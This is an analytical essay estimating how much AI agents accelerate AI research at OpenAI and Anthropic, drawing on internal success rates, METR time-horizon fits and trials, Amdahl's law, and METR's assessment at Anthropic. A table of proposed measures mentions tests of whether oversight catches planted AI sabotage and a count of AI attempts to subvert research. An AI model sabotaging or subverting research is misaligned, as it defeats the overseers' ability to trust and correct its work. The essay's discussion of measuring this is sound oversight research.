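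Some parts of research hardly appear in the data because researchers seldom delegate them. High-level planning made up a very small share of the text that agents produced in August. In interviews for the November report, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports.

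Infobae also describes a survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The survey's comparison is close to the one behind the "High" level of AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, though a preference is weaker evidence than a measured impact. An agent that fails at half its longer tasks can still be very useful, since it works quickly and a researcher can run several at once. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at their daily peak, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

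### What time horizon do these rates imply?

METR's S-shaped curve has two adjustable parameters, so the two October rates are just enough to fit it. The fit gives a rough time horizon for real work at OpenAI.

The geometric mean is the natural choice of a single length for each band because the curve uses doublings of length. It is 2.83 hours for the shorter band and 5.66 hours for the longer one. A success rate of 46% means odds of 0.46 to 0.54, whose natural logarithm is −0.16. For 35%, the logarithm is −0.62. Because the two lengths are exactly one doubling apart, the difference between the logarithms, 0.46, is the steepness β.

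The 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours, which is 0.16 / 0.46 = 0.35 doublings shorter than 2.83 hours. For an 80% success rate, the task must be another 1.39 / 0.46 = 3.02 doublings shorter, or about 16 minutes.

The 50% figure is reasonably stable because it is close to the data. The 80% figure is fragile, because it lies more than three doublings below the middle of the shorter band. This is how both horizons change if the success rates are wrong by two percentage points:

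| 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (reported) | 35% (reported) | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 46% | 37% | 2.1 hours | 10 minutes |
| 46% | 33% | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| 48% | 33% | 2.6 hours | 34 minutes |
| 44% | 37% | 1.6 hours | 4 minutes |

Errors this small are likely when an AI classifier judges success and someone has to estimate each task's length. The 80% horizon could easily be 8 or 32 minutes instead of 16.

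The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter in seven months. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and limited the growth of the 80% horizon. Agents may well have become much better at 20-minute tasks, but the calculation included no tasks of that length, so the improvement wouldn't show up in it.

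### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside the laboratories contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam estimates METR horizons for newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and compares them with the horizons implied by the companies' own data. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the scenario *AI 2027* are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

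Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a short document on how the company built and tested the model, updated on 13 October according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Naam also estimates that the best models of early September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the two October bands, given how uncertain both are. The small difference between the companies fits thezvi's view in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model is a substantial advance for Google but no reason to switch from the best OpenAI and Anthropic models.

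Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, since tasks that a program can grade tend to be clearly defined. The gap is also growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The flattening of the curve could partly explain that slow growth. At 50% success, growth in the OpenAI data is fairly close to METR's.

The difference in level is much harder to dismiss. Suppose GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks, with a typical β of 0.6. It should then succeed at 91% of tasks in the middle of OpenAI's shorter band and 84% in the middle of the longer one, but the actual rates were 46% and 35%.

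Messiness could plausibly cause a gap of that size. Kwa and colleagues measured a drop of 8 percentage points in success per messiness factor. At that rate, a shortfall of 45 to 49 points would correspond to about six more factors than METR's average task has. That would give OpenAI's tasks a messiness score of around 9, which is about the low end of the range for research papers. This is only a rough check, because METR's own tasks don't score that high.

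### How much could the objections explain?

Naam responds to three objections to the comparison: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index probably explains little of the factor of 33. That factor is about five doublings, so at roughly 5 index points per doubling, the conversion would have to be wrong by about 25 points to explain it, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A check that doesn't use the index also gives a similar estimate. If Naam used the same 12 minutes for OpenAI in both comparisons, the benchmark estimate for OpenAI's models is about 6.6 hours. METR's 80% horizons are usually about a sixth of its 50% horizons, and a sixth of a 40-hour week is 6.7 hours. METR's own measurements, which are uncertain by a factor of two, are a bigger source of error than the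 index.

A lead by Anthropic could affect only the larger ratios. The ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's internal results with the best models from any company, so it would be too high if those models were much better than the ones OpenAI's staff use. The ratio of 33 is based on matching models, so it would not change. A lead could therefore explain at most a factor of four. On the Epoch index, the two companies' best models were level at the start of September.

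Anthropic could have a larger lead in real research than in benchmarks, but outsiders have little evidence for comparing the companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic has said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The 26% figure can't be converted into a success rate like OpenAI's.

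A more serious objection is that some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible. METR includes a task only if it is known to be possible, but researchers can easily ask for something that no engineer could deliver, such as a model score that the data can't support or a fix to a program on a machine the agent has no permission to use. If 20% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have succeeded at 57.5% of the possible tasks in the shorter band and about 44% in the longer one. The same curve would then give horizons of 4.1 hours at 50% and 44 minutes at 80%. That would shrink the gap at 80% by a factor of about 2.7.

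Impossible tasks could account for nearly all of the gap only if they made up more than half of the tasks, which seems unlikely. Even if every failure in the shorter band came from an impossible task, and the longer band had the same share of impossible tasks, agents would succeed at only 76% of the possible tasks in the longer band.

What counts as "human time" may matter as much as any of these. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled newcomers, whereas OpenAI's estimates are for a human who could be either a newcomer or a colleague who knows the project well. If they are for a colleague, a newcomer would need longer (roughly 80 minutes more per job, going by METR's small comparison), so the agents' horizons would also be longer on METR's scale.

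These corrections add up. The last column shows how many times longer the 6.6-hour benchmark estimate is.

| Assumption | 80% horizon at OpenAI | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The two October bands as reported | 16 minutes | 24 times |
| 20% of the tasks are impossible | 44 minutes | 9 times |
| Newcomers would also need 80 extra minutes | 2 hours 4 minutes | 3 times |

With both corrections, the remaining gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. But both corrections rest on guesses, and both shrink the gap. Tasks with uncertain outcomes would probably widen it again if somebody could score them. Naam is right that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of task that a researcher can safely hand to an agent today. But the ratio of 33 is much weaker evidence that agents are 33 times less capable than the benchmarks suggest.

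### When researchers change what they delegate

OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers learn which jobs agents do well and hand over more of them, so the success rate can rise even if the models stay the same. They also delegate more ambitious tasks as the models improve, which lowers the rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found signs of growing ambition outside OpenAI. Among people with personal Codex accounts, the share who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

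At OpenAI, the mix of work given to agents has shifted partly towards what they do best. Research and infrastructure code made up most of the agents' output in January. That category grew during the year, but technical help and monitoring also grew notably, and agents succeed at those about 75% of the time, compared with 43% for building research infrastructure. If 30% of all tasks moved from the harder kind to the easier kinds, the overall success rate would rise by about 10 points with no improvement in the agents. About 70% of tasks would have had to move to produce the full 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks. Better delegation therefore probably explains some of the rise but not most of it.

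It could widen or narrow the gap with METR, possibly by a lot. If monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks were equally long, success rates of 79% on the first and 25% on the second would imply time horizons that differ by a factor of 16 with METR's typical curve, or 39 with the flatter curve from OpenAI's data. The difference between two kinds of work in one company could therefore be as large as the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work. Differences can be even larger outside software. In January, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

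OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by keeping a fixed sample of old tasks, with the code and data as they stood at the time, and giving it to every new model. Changes in delegation would then not affect the score. The company would have to keep the finished work out of its training data, or later models might succeed by remembering what the researchers did.

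## Does success at tasks speed up research as a whole?

A laboratory can't work out how much faster its research is going from the number of tasks that agents finish, even with a perfect count. People easily confuse four quantities: the number of tasks completed; a worker's speed, or how much sooner an engineer finishes the day's work with AI than without it; a project's speed, which also depends on things the workers can't hurry, such as how long a training run takes; and the pace of AI progress, usually measured by how quickly the best models' scores rise. A big gain in the first can produce successively smaller gains in the other three.

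### From tasks to a worker's time

Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, and the agent has a 46% chance of success, which was the success rate of OpenAI's agents in October on tasks of about that length. The researcher still has to check the result. If a check takes 20 minutes, and the researcher redoes every failed task by hand, the average time spent is 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours, which makes the researcher about 1.5 times faster. If a check takes an hour, the researcher is about 1.15 times faster, and at about an hour and 23 minutes the speed-up disappears.

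In general, handing a task to an agent saves time only if checking the result takes less time than the task's length multiplied by the success rate. This rule slightly underestimates the savings, because a failed attempt often contains something useful. But it also assumes that the researcher catches every mistake, and missed mistakes reduce the savings.

### METR's trials with developers

In early 2025, METR directly measured how AI affected developers' speed. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

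The 19% figure is out of date, because both the tools and people's skill with them have changed a great deal. The gap between the developers' believed and measured speed is still a good reason to be careful with anyone's estimate of their own speed.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the time savings were probably larger than these estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of their size.

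The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks, and one described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

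Holding back a single task like that can hide the whole effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour jobs on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour job that takes two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer leaves the long job out of the trial, METR measures no saving.

Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would probably drive away even more of the developers who rely on AI most.

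A trial that timed everything perfectly could still mislead, because speed can increase more than value does. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about the two separately. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times faster at making charts, but if nine of those charts weren't worth making before, the engineer's work hasn't become ten times more valuable.

### From workers to projects

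Now take a project that lasts ten weeks. People spend six of them writing code and analysing results, and the other four go on training runs that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the people's work ten times faster, their six weeks shrink to 0.6, and the project takes 4.6 weeks. It is about 2.2 times faster, not ten. The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

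where f is the share of the time that AI affects and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

| How much faster the affected work gets | 30% of the work affected | 60% affected | 90% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 1.4 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| No limit | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 |

Coding and analysis make up 60% of the work, so even doing them instantly would make the project only 2.5 times faster. If people need an extra week to review the agents' work, the project takes 5.6 weeks and the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8. The researchers could start a second project while they wait for the first one's training runs, but both projects would need GPUs.

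The formula is too strict in assuming that extra work of one kind can't make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a team with plenty of programming time can write more efficient training code and run more experiments on the same GPUs. Economists often allow for this with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results.

In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If code and everything else that goes into research matter equally, a researcher's output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else. Eight times the code, with everything else unchanged, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what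 a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

The factor of eight is the weakest part of this. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and half of the new code hardly matters, useful code has grown only 2.7 times and output 1.6 times. A colleague of Kwa's made much the same objection.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence about the pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on unreleased models, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR.

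METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so the company had made about two years of progress in one. Other ways of analysing the data gave different answers:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
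| Anthropic's own earlier figure, for the release of Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Range from other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

The 1.4 is the most awkward of these figures, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists it among the report's important limitations. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and weaken the case for a doubling. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would leave the case mostly intact.

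METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace of progress has risen by 90%, and AI accounts for 72 percentage points of that increase. Without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

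Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

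### Can people be 12 times faster if progress has only doubled?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

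The two figures are consistent. If employees are 12 times faster at work that takes up 55% of the total time, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 2.0.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a similar figure for individual researchers from a doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve through both better software and more training compute. If each supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

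Better software depends on both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speed-up has to be the square of the overall improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement requires them to work four to nine times faster. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because the easiest ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster.

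The match between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Amdahl calculation gives an overall speed-up of 1.85 even if employees are only six times faster. A doubling of progress is therefore almost as consistent with 6 as with 12. Cotra's figure also depends on computing power for experiments growing no faster than before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that it did. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy or reassign more GPUs for testing them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use a separate budget. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

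(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration, and AI's share falls from METR's 80% to 44%. To improve software 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need to be about 5.3 times faster if research compute stayed the same, but only 2.5 times faster if compute also grew 2.5 times.

There is no public information on whether Anthropic increased its research compute this much, so the 44% only illustrates what could have happened. The two percentages also measure slightly different things. If AI was Anthropic's reason for buying the extra GPUs, AI still helped cause the progress they made possible. But if AI could not have produced the acceleration without them, a GPU shortage could slow it down.

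### Why a faster company isn't an automated one

A laboratory's models may improve twice as fast while people still choose every important experiment. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR concluded that AI working by itself can't yet produce major advances in the core work of training a model, though researchers had seen early hints that this could change soon.

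The index couldn't have settled this, because it measures how good the finished models are, and a model's score is the same whether a person or an agent found the improvement behind it. The benchmarks also consist mostly of well-specified tasks whose answers a program can check. METR isn't sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work, which includes much of what the researchers themselves do.

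### Measuring what benchmarks miss

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Sorted by the question they help to answer, they are:

| Question | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Can AI do research tasks? | Scores on research benchmarks; experiments comparing people, AI, and people working with AI |
| Are researchers faster, and at what? | Staff surveys; automatic tracking of how researchers spend their time |
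| Is AI progress faster? | The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score |
| How far has automation gone? | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; what the company uses its computing power for; computing's share of research spending |
| Who makes the decisions? | AI's part in high-stakes decisions; lists of what agents may do without approval |
| Would anyone notice a problem? | The share of AI-made work with defects; tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; a count of real attempts by AI to subvert research |

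Time tracking would show how much of the work AI has left untouched, which is the largest gap in the calculations above. The 60% figure for the ten-week project was invented, and changing it to 90% more than doubles the result. Chan and colleagues expect time tracking to be fairly feasible but to raise privacy problems.

The defect rate would show how much people need to check agents' work. To measure it, a company has to label which code and analyses came from AI and later check them for defects. Chan and colleagues rate this as one of the most laborious measures, but it is the only one of the 14 likely to reveal that reviewers had missed a bug like the one in SmolLM3's random numbers.

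A record of how the company divides its computing power could settle most of the disagreement between METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44%. The two measures of decision-making would help distinguish AI systems that assist people from those that act on their own. If AI systems gain permission to start large training runs without approval, the company has automated a decision that can't be detected from a rise in benchmark scores.

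Companies will be reluctant to publish some of this, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. METR faced this problem on its visit to Anthropic, where it saw data on staffing, computing power and spending on agents but could publish little of it. Midway through the visit, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable, as Bot Mutiny notes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

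### Will the bottlenecks hold?

Cotra thinks they may give way very quickly. Faster researchers produce a better model sooner, which makes them faster still. A naive extrapolation of this loop reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months. thezvi agrees that the loop is already running and points out that informed forecasters had expected less. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

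But METR is not confident about the missing bottlenecks and changed its mind about them several times as it saw more data. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge it.

The case for slower growth starts with the parts of research that AI hasn't sped up. After the tenfold speed-up, the ten-week project still takes 4.6 weeks, four of which are training runs. Making the agents another ten times faster would save only about half a week. To go much faster, the laboratory would have to shorten the runs, skip some, or buy more GPUs. If Naam is right that agents are improving slowly on real tasks, AI may also take longer than the forecasts assume to speed up the rest of the work.

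Progress can also speed up for reasons that don't repeat. Epoch AI found that the reasoning models of 2024 brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend. AI assistance is unlikely to have caused much of that change, because in early 2025 AI was still slowing down the experienced developers in METR's study. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent doubling partly a return to normal.

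The evidence favours continued fast progress over the next year, because METR had unusually good access when it looked for obstacles and found none. That finding is much weaker evidence for the runaway growth in Cotra's extrapolation. Cotra's argument also implies that a steady pace would be easy to mistake for a sign that AI's contribution had stopped growing. Ideas get harder to find, and the number of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more each year just to keep progress at twice its former speed. If Anthropic's models are still improving at today's pace in October 2027, AI will probably be doing a good deal more of the research than it does now.
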